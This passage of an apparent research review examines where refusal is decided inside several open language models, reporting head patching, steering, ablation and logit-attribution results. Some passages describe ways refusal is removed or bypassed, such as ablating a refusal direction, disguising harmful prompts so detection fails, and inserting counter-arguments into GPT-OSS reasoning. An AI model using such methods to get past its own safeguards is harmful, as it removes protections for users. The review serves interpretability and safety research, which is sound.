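|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | L17.H17 | 0.47 | 1.1% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | L13.H7 | 0.41 | 3.4% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | L13.H2 | 0.50 | 8.4% | 2 of 3 |

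(Frank lists the depth of Phi-4-mini's gate as 33%, but layer 13 of 32 is at 41%.)

The knockout results for Phi-4-mini fit the account less well than the count suggests. When Frank removed the gate, the model's top amplifier, L16.H13, became about 4.5% stronger. Only three heads clearly weakened, all in layers 26 and 29, and the change in a fourth was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The gate's influence therefore seems to bypass the nearest and most important amplifier.

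### How much the gate controls

A necessity of 1.13% is a small effect. Suppose the control answer has an average value of 1.0 after the control question and 3.0 after the sensitive one. Patching the gate would lower the second value to about 2.98, so the model would treat the sensitive question almost exactly as before.

The percentage is also hard to interpret as a share of routing, because the gap reflects topic as well as policy. Even a model with no censorship would give a low probability to an answer about the Berlin Wall after a question about Tiananmen Square, because the answer describes the wrong event. The gate may account for more than 1.13% of the policy part of the gap, but some of its effect may also come from information about which event the question concerns. The second possibility is plausible given the earlier finding that Qwen3-8B stores topic and policy along the same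 direction.

Qwen3-8B also did not refuse most of the sensitive questions. It refused all eight questions about Tiananmen, one of eight about Falun Gong and none on the other 13 topics, as classified by a panel of three language models. Human raters applied a broader standard for refusal in a later run, but even then one rater counted 22 refusals in 120 answers and another counted 44. The gate therefore helps explain how Qwen treats sensitive topics differently, and refusal is only one of the ways it does so.

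Feed-forward blocks contribute too. When Frank patched the most influential of these blocks in Qwen3-8B, the effect on an internal measure of sensitivity was 5.2 to 8.7, compared with about 2 for the gate. The comparison is uneven because a block is much larger than a single head, but it shows that much of the relevant information travels outside the attention heads. The gate still had an effect on prompts where the feed-forward share was high (1.84, against 2.22 on other prompts), so the two pathways seem to work in parallel.

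The most direct test of the gate's effect on refusal used Phi-4-mini's actual answers. Frank generated 720 answers to 120 prompts under six conditions, and two people labelled 198 of them, 33 per condition, without knowing which heads had been changed. They agreed on 194, and a third person settled the rest.

| Intervention in Phi-4-mini | Refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
| Gate head only | 32 of 33 |
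| Ten heads across several layers | 8 of 33 |
| An older, mixed group of 26 heads | 14 of 33 |

Ablating the gate changed at most one of these answers, though it should have changed most of them if the gate alone decided whether to refuse. The ten-head result is strong evidence that attention heads jointly control refusal in this model. Of the 15 prompts that appeared in both sets of labelled answers, 11 changed from refusal to something else and none changed the other way. Because the ten heads lie in several layers, the result doesn't show that the outcome is decided at the gate's depth. Frank also chose the labelled subset after the experiment had begun, but without looking at the answers or their scores.

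The result was less favourable still in Gemma-2-2B, where even changing whole bands of heads reduced refusals only from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30, by an automated count. This was despite Gemma having the largest necessity score of the three models and a clear link from the gate to later heads. Frank includes this negative result as a warning that an internal dependence need not carry over to behaviour.

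A further check on Phi-4-mini supports the same conclusion. Across 96 cases, the change in an internal measure of sensitivity correlated with refusal at 0.43, but the correlation vanished (−0.09) once Frank compared cases within the same intervention. The measure distinguished strong interventions from weak ones but did not predict which prompts the model would stop refusing.

Steering gives better evidence that the middle layers matter. In Qwen3-8B, Frank subtracted a direction for sensitive content just before the gate, and refusals of the Tiananmen questions fell gradually from eight of eight to none. Adding the direction to control questions made the model refuse 75% of the questions in two topic categories, but in two others it never refused and gave politically slanted answers instead. The strength of the mid-layer signal therefore influences the response, but other information in the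 prompt must help determine whether the model refuses or slants its answer.

Frank's results show that one head near the middle of the stack, the gate, carries information about sensitive content and that some later heads respond to it. This is a weaker claim than "the gate decides". The results do not establish late-layer independence, as defined at the start of this report, because no test holds the gate's state fixed and varies everything after it.

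### When the gate misses its signal

Frank also altered the form of sensitive prompts so that the models' usual detection no longer recognised them. This experiment is the most relevant to early commitment because it tests whether later layers can still cause a refusal when the gate receives no usable signal. Frank used harmful requests for Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, and political questions for Qwen3-8B.

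The models mostly stopped refusing. At the layer where each model's detection signal is normally strongest, that signal fell by 66% in Qwen, 70% in Gemma and 88% in Phi. This layer is in the middle of the network, close to the gate, in Gemma and Phi, but it is the last layer in Qwen. In a pilot with eight prompts, Qwen's signal was also missing at the gate layer, where altered prompts scored slightly below harmless controls (5.1 against 7.3).

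The gate's influence, measured by patching, fell at the same time by 99% in Gemma and Phi and by 70% in Qwen. This is partly the same finding, because if an altered prompt leaves the gate in nearly the same state as a control prompt does, swapping the two states can hardly change anything. Frank measured this influence along an internal direction, not in the models' answers.

Frank then put the gate's normal activation, taken from the unaltered prompt, into the altered run. In Phi-4-mini, an automated check counted 58 refusals in 120 answers, up from none. The layers after the gate could therefore still produce a refusal when given the right signal. Together with the knockout, this suggests that Phi has several routes to refusal. The gate can often start a refusal without the other signals, and Phi can still refuse when the gate is missing. In Qwen3-8B, restoring the gate or up to ten heads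 produced no refusals. Frank restored only attention heads at the last prompt token, so the missing signal may have been in the feed-forward blocks or at other positions.

In Phi-4-mini, the probe could not distinguish altered prompts from harmless ones at the gate layer, but at layers 24 to 29 the altered prompts' score rose above that of the harmless ones. This could be early commitment, with the later layers detecting the harm after the gate has let the request through, or the rise could have another cause, such as a response to the unusual form of the prompt. Frank leaves open whether the later layers recovered the meaning.

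Whether the later layers recovered the meaning matters a great deal for the strong version of early commitment. If they did and the model still complied, the information needed to correct the outcome was available but went unused. Otherwise, the experiment shows only that a model doesn't refuse a request when it fails to recognise what the request means.

### What earlier versions claimed

In an earlier version of the paper, Frank described routing as "early-commitment" and stated that hiding content from the detection layers defeats the policy whether or not deeper layers reconstruct it, but acknowledged that the experiment had not shown any reconstruction. The current version reports only a fall in the early signal and a partial later recovery whose meaning is unknown, and suggests testing detection at more than one depth.

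Some of the circuit evidence has also weakened. The earlier version reported that removing the gate in Gemma-2-2B suppressed three of five amplifiers. Two of those five heads are in layers before the gate, including one of the three counted as suppressed. A head can't influence an earlier layer, so Frank now attributes that head's apparent suppression to the rescaling of the final residual stream. Excluding both heads leaves two of three amplifiers suppressed, as shown in the table above.

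The largest change is a narrower claim about how widely the pattern holds. In the earlier version, Frank reported the same gate and amplifier arrangement in twelve models from six developers, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The current version makes this claim only for the three models with a full analysis. It describes the results for the other nine as screens, because Frank did not remove the candidate gate in those models or check their answers.

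The screens don't support a general rule that the gate lies in the middle. In the five of these nine models for which Frank lists a depth, the selected head was between 79% and 99% of the way up the stack:

| Model | Selected head | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | L38.H25 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-32B | L56.H3 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | L25.H1 | 0.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | L38.H14 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | L79.H11 | 0.99 |

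The selected head in Qwen2.5-72B is in the last layer, so it has no later heads to trigger and is not a gate in Frank's sense. In Llama-3.3-70B, the selected head is much earlier, in layer 26, but its sufficiency was slightly negative, so it is not a gate either. In all four families where Frank compared two sizes, the selected head was deeper in the larger model. This may be a real effect of scale, or the method may pick a different kind of head in larger models.

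### Other searches point to other layers

A search of the feed-forward blocks gave nearly the opposite result. In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tried to make models refuse chosen categories of request more reliably by editing only the weights that matter for refusal. To find those weights, they estimated how strongly each output channel of the feed-forward blocks affected the difference between refusing and complying. In Llama-3.1-8B, the channels with the largest estimated effects were mostly in layers 1 to 6 and the last layer, with few in between.

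This doesn't contradict Frank's result, because Kasliwal and colleagues didn't score attention heads and so could not have found a gate head. They also compared runs in which the response had already begun, by adding either the opening of a refusal or the opening of a compliant answer to a harmful prompt. One would expect early layers to register the different opening words and the last layer to produce different next words, regardless of which layer normally chooses between the two responses.

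Their editing results show that the choice of channels matters, but that editing other channels can produce much of the same effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, editing the selected channels raised refusals of crime-related requests from 42.2% to 83.6%. Editing the lowest-scoring channels, with the same training data and settings, still raised them to 65.0%. In Gemma-3-4B, refusals rose from 34.8% to 90.8% with the selected channels and to 79.8% with the lowest-scoring ones. A successful edit shows that training can install refusal at a location, but it doesn't show that the original model settles refusal there.

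Khindkar and Povarova (2026) present evidence closer to Frank's in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, which studies the 42-layer model Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They removed the 250 features most associated with harmful prompts from one layer at a time, and a language model rated the answers' compliance from 0 to 5.

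| Layer | Relative depth | Increase in compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| 31 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The effect thus emerged somewhere between layers 9 and 20, which agrees well with the gate depths in Frank's three models. But it was almost as large at layer 31, so the model was still using this information after the middle layers. The estimates are rough because they come from 20 harmful prompts and only three layers. At layer 31, the 95% interval runs from 0.15 to 1.50.

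Some of the late effect was a change in wording. After the removal at layer 31, the model often replaced a first-person refusal with a warning that the request was dangerous. Only 10% of its answers neither refused nor deflected, compared with 25% after the removal at layer 20. Even at layer 20, the harmful-content direction affects how the model refuses. Khindkar and Povarova added it to prompts asking about the model's hidden instructions. The model normally declined these prompts and still declined most of them, but words and phrases typical of safety refusals rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Adding random directions of the same size gave between 1.13 and 2.16.

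Frank also screened Gemma-2-9B. The directional intervention had its largest effect on a head in layer 24, while patching selected one in layer 38. Both screens measured the probability of the answer to the control question, not refusals. Khindkar and Povarova examined the model's answers, but by removing features from the residual stream, which combines the outputs of all earlier heads and feed-forward blocks. Layer 20 is the earliest of their three layers at which the removal clearly mattered, but the component that wrote the information could be in any layer up to that point.

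## Llama-3.1 settles its refusal earlier than OLMo-3

Reblitz-Richardson tested how late in the network a refusal can still change, which the searches for gate heads and features do not show, by adding or removing harmful content at a chosen layer and measuring whether an internal refusal signal changed in response. Both models tested have 32 layers. Removing harmful content at layer 16 no longer lowered the signal in Llama-3.1-8B, but it still did in OLMo-3-7B, a model from the research institute Ai2. This suggests that two models can settle a refusal at different depths, but the evidence comes from a few dozen requests per model, and a change in the signal need not change the answer.

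### Adding and removing harm

Reblitz-Richardson used pairs of requests with similar wording but different intent. A typical pair has one request for help embezzling an employer's money and one for help managing it honestly. Patching from the harmful run into the harmless one adds harm to the harmless request, and patching in the other direction removes harm from the harmful request.

Reblitz-Richardson measured how far the activation extends along the refusal direction at the decision token, the control token that ends the prompt. Adding harm should raise this value and removing harm should lower it. Activations differ in scale between models, so the sign of a change and its consistency across pairs are easier to compare than its size.

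Llama refused 83% to 100% of the harmful requests in the first set of pairs, and patching moved its refusal signal up in some pairs and down in others. A companion paper, *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), attributes this to a ceiling effect, in which the signal was already so high that it had little room to move. The same patches changed a separate signal for moral judgment consistently, so the patching worked. For the main test, Reblitz-Richardson therefore used a second set of 36 pairs with finely graded severity, chosen so that Llama refused between 40% and 70% of the harmful requests.

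### Removal stops working between layers 14 and 16

At layer 16, adding harm raised Llama's refusal signal by 0.142, with a 95% interval from 0.086 to 0.212, and 81% of the pairs moved in the expected direction. Removing harm changed the signal by only −0.014. The interval ran from −0.084 to 0.052, and 51% of the pairs moved in the expected direction, about what chance would give. Removal had worked at lower layers:

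| Layer | Relative depth | Effect of removing harm in Llama | Interval excludes zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | −0.12 | Yes |
| 12 | 0.38 | −0.11 | Yes |
| 14 | 0.44 | −0.20 | Yes |
| 16 | 0.50 | −0.014 | No |

In OLMo, removing harm at layer 16 changed the signal by −0.62, and the change was consistent across pairs. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that Llama commits before layer 16 and that OLMo commits at layer 16 or later.

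In every model, patching a request's content stops having an effect at some depth. Llama reaches that depth with half its layers still to run, and OLMo reaches it later. A ceiling effect probably doesn't explain Llama's result, because the new pairs left room for the signal to fall and removal did lower it at earlier layers.

The result is weaker than the word "commits" suggests, because adding harm at layer 16 still raised Llama's refusal signal. If the model had settled its response to every request by then, the patch should not have changed the signal for harmless requests either. The experiment therefore supports input independence, as defined at the start of this report, only for harmful requests, whose refusal signal no longer depends on the harmful content by layer 16. It also does not show that later layers cannot change the outcome. In the same model, Maskey and colleagues found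 signs that refusal depends on many attention heads in the late layers.

In the companion paper, Reblitz-Richardson warns against treating two effects as different in kind because only one passes a detection threshold, but the early-commitment verdict relies on such a comparison. The interval at layer 16 reaches −0.084, not far from the estimates of −0.11 at layer 12 and −0.12 at layer 8, and Reblitz-Richardson gives no interval for the difference between layers.

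OLMo's result has a different weakness. Reblitz-Richardson could not check the change in OLMo's refusal signal against its answers, because OLMo refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in a set graded by severity. OLMo refused 57.5% to 62% of the harmful requests in another set, depending on the test setup. Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction at layer 16 while OLMo answered 100 requests from that second set. OLMo switched from compliance to refusal on 33 of them and from refusal to compliance on 17, while removing random directions changed none. Intervening at layer 16 can therefore still change whether OLMo refuses. But this intervention also acted on every token of the answer as OLMo generated it, and there is no matching test on Llama.

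### How a measurement after commitment can mislead

Reblitz-Richardson first read the layer-16 result as a special property of Llama, a latch that lets refusal rise but not fall. To compare models on this, Reblitz-Richardson used an asymmetry score. If a is the effect of adding harm and r the effect of removing it, then

A = (|a| − |r|) / (|a| + |r|)

The score is 1 if only adding harm has an effect, −1 if only removing it does, and 0 if both effects are equally large. At layer 16, Llama scored (0.142 − 0.014) / (0.142 + 0.014) = 0.82 and OLMo scored −0.20. The gap was 1.03, with an interval from 0.16 to 1.61, so it looked like a real difference in mechanism.

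The layer sweep undermined this reading. Removal worked in Llama up to layer 14, so the score at layer 16 described the model after it had stopped responding to removal, while OLMo was still responding. Reblitz-Richardson therefore measured both models again at layer 12, where both respond:

| Layer | Llama | OLMo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.82 | −0.20 | 1.03 |
| 12 | −0.28 | −0.54 | 0.26 |

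At layer 12, removing harm had a larger estimated effect than adding it in both models. Llama's interval runs from −0.47 to 0.03, so its two effects may be equally large, and there is no interval for the remaining difference of 0.26. The latch resulted from the layer at which Reblitz-Richardson measured. Comparing the models by relative depth would not have revealed the problem, because layer 16 is halfway through both, and models at the same relative depth can be at different stages of the computation.

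The correction is itself limited because Reblitz-Richardson chose layer 12 from the range where removal was already known to work in Llama, which made a high asymmetry score there unlikely. The effect sizes are also unstable. Removing harm from Llama at layer 12 changed the signal by −0.11 in the layer sweep but by −0.57 in the full set of tests.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, found an asymmetry in the opposite direction. They gave Qwen2.5-7B two-choice questions and told it either to answer or to withhold the answer, then copied activations between the two runs. Across layers 16 to 26 of 28, patching a single position made the model favour the withheld answer. The reverse patch at one position did not restore the refusal, but patching three positions at layer 16 made the model refuse in 84% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same general pattern.

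This is compatible with Reblitz-Richardson's result, because withholding an answer on instruction differs from refusing a harmful request, and Liu and colleagues copied whole activations at the end of the prompt. But it means that neither asymmetry can be generalized to all refusals. When Liu and colleagues told Qwen to give the wrong option instead of refusing, single-position patches worked in both directions, so the asymmetry also depends on what the model is told to do.

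### Which information refusal uses in OLMo

The same patches can show which part of a request's content influences refusal. Reblitz-Richardson took the directions along which morally loaded text differs most from neutral text, then restricted the patch to the first k of them. If r is a readout, such as the refusal signal, then

R(k) = change in r from the restricted patch / change in r from the full patch

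A value of 1 means that these k directions carry everything in the content that affects the readout. Reblitz-Richardson calculated R(k) for refusal and for a second readout at the decision token, which separates approving from disapproving moral judgments. The refusal results for OLMo at layer 16 combine 23 original pairs with 19 from a replication:

| Moral directions in the patch | Moral judgment | Refusal |
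|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Patching more moral directions transfers more of the effect on judgment, but the effect on refusal stops growing after three directions. A patch restricted to one direction for harm, computed from harmful and harmless requests, transfers 0.33 of the effect on refusal. Random directions transfer almost nothing. The refusal values closely fit a simple formula in which refusal follows the judgment curve up to a ceiling of 0.25. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusal depends on harm but not on most of the moral content that its judgment uses.

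That conclusion describes the part of refusal that depends on the moral directions better than it describes refusal as a whole. About 76% of the effect on refusal lies outside the 16 moral directions. The harm direction reproduces only a third of the full effect, so most of what influences OLMo's refusal is in neither the moral directions nor the harm direction. The remaining influence may be a richer representation of harm, or something else that differs between the paired requests.

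The contrast with judgment is also uncertain. The two readouts differed by 0.21, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39, and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that resolving the difference would take about 140 pairs. The replication measured only refusal on new pairs. The flat refusal curve is better supported. At the last three steps, the original pairs gave 0.31, 0.26 and 0.27, and the new pairs gave 0.22, 0.16 and 0.20.

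A separate result complicates the idea that refusal ignores moral judgment. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the judgment direction at layer 16, OLMo refused 74 of 100 harmful requests, up from 62, and no request changed from refusal to compliance. The change may mean that moral judgment affects refusal, or that the removed direction also carried something else that does.

### Broader moral content in Llama

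At layer 12 in Llama, moral directions transferred 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment. The harm direction alone transferred 0.59. Refusal in Llama therefore seems to draw on much the same moral content as judgment.

This broad moral content is not simply a more detailed representation of harm, at least as harm is represented by the four directions Reblitz-Richardson built to test this. The overlap between these harm directions and the moral directions that drive Llama's refusal was 0.21, no more than the 0.24 for four directions built from positive and negative sentiment.

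The comparison with OLMo depends on depth here too, because OLMo's refusal and judgment separate clearly only at layer 16. At layer 12, OLMo's transfer was 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgment, a gap of 0.10, compared with a gap of 0.42 for the widest patch at layer 16. Even at layer 12, Llama's refusal used about twice as much of the moral content as OLMo's did.

Qwen2.5-7B falls between the two. Moral directions transferred 0.54 of the effect on its refusal, compared with 0.38 for the harm direction alone. The gap to judgment was 0.12, but with 19 pairs the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.25, so Reblitz-Richardson leaves Qwen unclassified. Qwen resembled OLMo in its response to changed content, since both adding and removing harm still moved the refusal signal at layer 14 of 28.

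### Removing refusal also affects Llama's moral judgment

If Llama's refusal uses broad moral content, interfering with it might damage moral judgment as well. Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from three models and tested them on harmful requests and on 48 moral scenarios with fixed answer choices:

| Model | Harmful requests refused, before and after | Moral judgments correct, before and after |
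|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5%, 0% | 75%, 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100%, 0% | 87.5%, 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90%, 47.5% | 75%, 60.4% |

Llama's accuracy fell by 14.6 percentage points, or seven scenarios, with an interval from 6 to 25 points. Removing random directions of the same size left accuracy at about 74.7%. At half strength, the intervention lowered accuracy by 8.3 points while the refusal rate remained at 90%, so the loss of accuracy did not depend on the model refusing less.

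This fits the patching evidence that refusal and moral judgment share information in Llama. Reblitz-Richardson argues that the ablation lowers accuracy because Llama's refusal draws on broad moral content and is settled early, but the first reason is enough to explain the loss. A model that drew on broad moral content but settled its refusal in the last few layers could lose accuracy in the same way. The ablation therefore doesn't help show when Llama settles its refusal.

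### Changing GPT-OSS's reasoning changes its decision

GPT-OSS-20B is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Reblitz-Richardson replaced part of this reasoning with text that argued for the opposite decision. The model switched from compliance to refusal on all seven harmless requests in the test, and from refusal to compliance on six of the ten harmful ones (five when Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test). It had therefore not fixed its decision on these requests before it began to reason.

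An earlier run had suggested the opposite, that refusal was irreversible, because arguments for complying changed none of seven refusals. But the model had refused those requests firmly from the start, while its responses to the harmless requests had plenty of room to change. Zero out of seven is also compatible with a true reversal rate as high as about 43%. Reblitz-Richardson obtained the later result by using arguments of increasing strength.

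The changed answers are evidence that the decision is reversible, but the internal measurements do not add support. Although the activation moved away from refusal as the arguments grew stronger, it moved at least as far along about one in five random directions. The inserted text therefore seems to have changed the activation broadly.

The GPT-OSS tests also measure a different kind of commitment from the Llama and OLMo tests. For Llama and OLMo, Reblitz-Richardson changed the content partway through the layers during prefill. In GPT-OSS, the new text passed through every layer before the answer, so it could change the decision at any of them. Llama could settle its response to a prompt by layer 16 and still respond differently after more text is added.

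### Does broader reading lead to earlier commitment?

Reblitz-Richardson combines the results into two comparisons, what refusal reads and when it commits:

| Model | What refusal reads | When or how it commits |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | Mainly harm | At or after layer 16 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | More than a single harm direction, otherwise unresolved | Still responds both ways at layer 14 of 28 |
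| Llama-3.1-8B | Broad moral content | Before layer 16 of 32 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Mainly harm, by correlation only | Reversible through its reasoning |

The model whose refusal reads the most broadly commits earliest, and the two that mainly read harm commit later or can reverse their decision. Reblitz-Richardson hypothesizes that the breadth of what refusal reads might predict how reversible it is. Only three models have a clear position on both comparisons, and they differ in developer, size, tokenizer and type of training, any of which could explain the pattern. The evidence for GPT-OSS is especially weak, because its reading is inferred from a similarity between directions and its commitment from altered text.

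Training the same base model in different ways could separate these explanations. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) did this in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* with Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, but did not test when each version commits. They trained each model on example answers, on examples with reasoning before the answer, or on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In Llama and Qwen, training on example answers or preferences made the refusal direction strongest relative to the other activations at around layers 22 to 30. With reasoning examples, its strength rose gradually through the layers without a sharp peak.

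The same starting model can therefore develop refusal differently across its layers depending on its training. The difference between Llama-3.1 and OLMo-3 could come from their safety training and have no direct link to how much moral content their refusals use. A more controlled test would add and remove harm at each layer in Nguyen and colleagues' three trained versions of Llama, to see whether the depth at which removal stops working changes with the training method.

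## Two cases in which the last layers write the outcome

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing harmful content no longer lowered the refusal signal after about the middle layer, but two studies from August and September 2026 found the largest effects close to the last layer. One examines refusal in a multilingual reasoning model, and the other examines how a safety reminder affects agents that use software tools. In both, the last layers strongly influence the output, but this doesn't show that the models choose there.

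### Harm looks alike in six languages

Sarvam-30B is an open reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so almost every layer has many small feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of one large block. According to Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-30B* documentation, the model has 19 layers and 128 experts, and a router picks six experts for each token. A shared expert also runs on every token.

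Kompella and Mahajan (2026) asked in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* why a model like this answers some harmful requests in Hindi or Tamil that it would refuse in English. They used 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless counterpart, in English and five Indian languages. For every language and layer, they computed a harm direction from the difference in average activations between the harmful and harmless requests.

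At layer 11, a relative depth of 0.58, the harm directions for different languages were nearly parallel. Their average cosine similarity was 0.95 between Indian languages and 0.90 between English and an Indian language. A probe identified the language of the prompt with 99.6% accuracy at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18, where chance was 17%. The middle layers therefore seem to represent harm in a common form, with much of the difference between languages removed. The signal was stronger in English, where the harm direction had a length of 37.4, compared with 22 to 25 in the other languages.

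A model that fails to refuse a harmful request in Hindi has therefore probably still detected the harm. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) supports this with Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. Adding a harm direction computed from well-resourced languages restored refusals in the other languages, though it had to be added more strongly for languages with fewer resources.

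Kompella and Mahajan also computed a refusal direction from the point in the generated text where Sarvam-30B gives its verdict. It was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction, with an average cosine similarity of at most 0.10 at every layer. The difference between refused and answered requests grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18, the last. They conclude that the model detects harm in the middle layers and writes the refusal in the late ones, along a different direction.

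Both measurements exaggerate the separation somewhat. The harm direction comes from the prompt and the refusal direction from the generated text, so they would probably differ even if the model used one signal for both. Even two random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that the residual stream tends to lengthen with depth because each layer adds to a running sum. This may account for some of the sixfold increase after layer 11, especially since Sarvam-30B's activations are unusually large at layer 18.

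### One push fades, but repeated pushes restore refusal

If the late layers simply read the harm signal and turned it into a refusal, strengthening that signal in the middle should make refusal words more likely at the output. Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction once, at layer 10, and used the logit lens to follow the log-probability of a refusal token:

| Layer | Without the push | With the push at layer 10 | Difference |
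|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −6.05 | −4.35 | +1.70 |
| 12 | −10.60 | −8.98 | +1.62 |
| 14 | −17.51 | −16.89 | +0.62 |
| 18 (output) | −38.39 | −39.70 | −1.31 |

They describe the gain as decaying within about two layers, but 95% of it remains at layer 12. It fades mostly between layers 12 and 14, and at the output the refusal token is slightly less likely than it would be without the push. Pushing at layer 15 alone had no effect, and pushing at several layers extended the gain by only one or two layers.

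This fading also occurs outside refusal. In *Stories in Space* (2026), a push along a direction for happiness disappeared within a few layers, which the paper attributes to later layers repairing the change. In that case, however, pushing at a range of layers did carry the effect to the output.

The result was very different when Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at layer 10 again for every token that the model generated. Sarvam-30B then refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered (95% interval: 50% to 78%). It refused only 4% of the harmless requests, and a random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful ones. They infer that the refusal builds up as the model generates text, rather than being determined by the harm signal in a single pass.

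The repeated push is good evidence that the harm signal can cause refusal, but weaker evidence that refusal needs many passes, because the two experiments differ in what they measure as well as in the number of pushes. The repeated test counted refusals in whole answers, while the table shows the log-probability of one token at one position. A log-probability of −38.39 means that the token had about two chances in 100 quadrillion of coming next. An immediate refusal may have been so unlikely because a reasoning model normally deliberates before it answers.

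A fairer comparison would be to push the activations once and then let the model write its full answer. A few interventions might be enough, since *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) reports that redirecting only the first few reasoning steps often kept the rest of the answer safe. That method inserts short phrases into the reasoning, so it doesn't test activation pushes directly.

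### Does the choice settle around layer 11?

Kompella and Mahajan then repeated the push at other layers, with the same strength setting each time. The success rate fell sharply after layer 10, and they read this as a sign that the model commits to refusing or complying at around layers 11 to 12. The last column below comes from a made-up rule in which no layer commits to anything:

| Layer of the push | Relative depth | Answers turned into refusals | Made-up rule |
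|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.26 | 87% | 99% |
| 8 | 0.42 | 93% | 92% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 80% | 77% |
| 12 | 0.63 | 47% | 50% |
| 14 | 0.74 | 29% | 23% |

The rule assumes that a push has an effect proportional to r, the number of layers that run after it, and that requests differ in how large an effect they need. The share turned into refusals is then

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.6(r − 6)))

The constants 0.6 and 6 were chosen to fit the five data points, which is easy to do with two constants, so the match is no evidence for the rule. But it shows that a steep drop can appear without any commitment. A steady loss of influence has little visible effect while almost every request still exceeds its threshold, then a large effect once many requests fall below theirs.

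The data are also too rough to locate a turning point. The push at layer 10 succeeded 80% of the time in this sweep but 65% in the main test. If results at one layer can vary by 15 points, the difference between 47% and 29% may not mean much.

The push may also lose strength because its size stays constant while the activations grow. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) found that activation size differs between layers and affects how strong a push must be to work. In Sarvam-30B, the push was about 27% as long as a typical activation at layer 10, and probably a smaller share at layer 14.

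A decline with depth can still reflect a real change in what the model uses. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of a model that processes images and text, found that pushes of equal size on the image tokens also had less effect in deeper layers. It then deleted the image tokens' activations one layer at a time. Deleting them in early layers severely damaged the answers, but deleting them after layer 12 barely changed them, so by then the model had already extracted the information it used from those positions. The equivalent test on Sarvam-30B would remove the harm signal at each layer, as Reblitz-Richardson did with Llama and OLMo, to find where the removal stops having an effect.

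Until someone runs that test, the sweep supports only the conclusion that the harm signal has strong causal influence in roughly the first half of the model and less after that. Even at layer 14, the push changed about twice as many answers as the random direction had at layer 10, so at least some outcomes were probably not yet fixed.

### A late writer and its opponent

To find out which components write the refusal, Kompella and Mahajan used direct logit attribution and a second method, gradient times activation. If s is the score of the refusal token and x(c) is the output of component c, the second method computes

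G(c) = x(c) · ∂s/∂x(c)

The derivative measures how much s would change if the component's output changed slightly, so the product estimates the component's total contribution to s. Unlike direct attribution, this estimate includes effects that pass through later components.

| Component | Direct attribution | Gradient times activation |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, layer 17 | −3.0 | Near zero |
| Attention, layer 18 | −2.0 | −8.9 |
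| Experts, layer 18 | +2.5 | +9.5 |

On this evidence, the experts in the last layer, layer 18, produce the refusal, and the attention heads in the same layer counteract it. The two methods agree less well than Kompella and Mahajan suggest. The largest direct contribution, from the experts in layer 17, almost vanishes under the second method. The experts in layer 18 score nearly four times as high under the second method as under the first. Effects on later components cannot explain this difference, because only a final rescaling and the output matrix follow those experts.

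Changing the components gives stronger evidence. Halving the output of the attention heads in layer 18 turned 54% of the answered harmful requests into refusals, with one unwanted refusal among 35 harmless requests. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose by only 9%. Cutting the same output to a quarter turned only 37% into refusals and nearly doubled the perplexity. Doubling the experts' output also produced refusals, but it degraded the text and more than doubled the perplexity, and the test used only six prompts. Altering only the attention heads with the highest attributions had no measurable effect, though most of those answers reached the length limit before giving a verdict.

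The attention result is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of "commits at layers 11 to 12". If the model had fixed its response at those layers, weakening one part of the last layer should not have reversed more than half of the outcomes. In the terms used at the start of this report, late-layer independence fails. However, the change presumably stayed in place throughout the answer, so it could also have changed the verdict by altering the model's written reasoning, as inserted text did in GPT-OSS-20B.

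The last feed-forward block may write a refusal in much the same way as it writes any other word. In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026), suppressing the feed-forward contributions disturbed the final choice of word more directly than suppressing attention did. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, found a closer parallel in Qwen2.5-7B by asking for one-word answers but prohibiting the obvious one, such as the capital of France without the word "Paris". On prompts where the obvious word was very likely, the last feed-forward block raised that word's score by 12.4 when the model broke the rule and by 9.7 when it obeyed. Attention in the same layer lowered the score by 0.8 and 1.2 respectively.

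### What recurred in a second model

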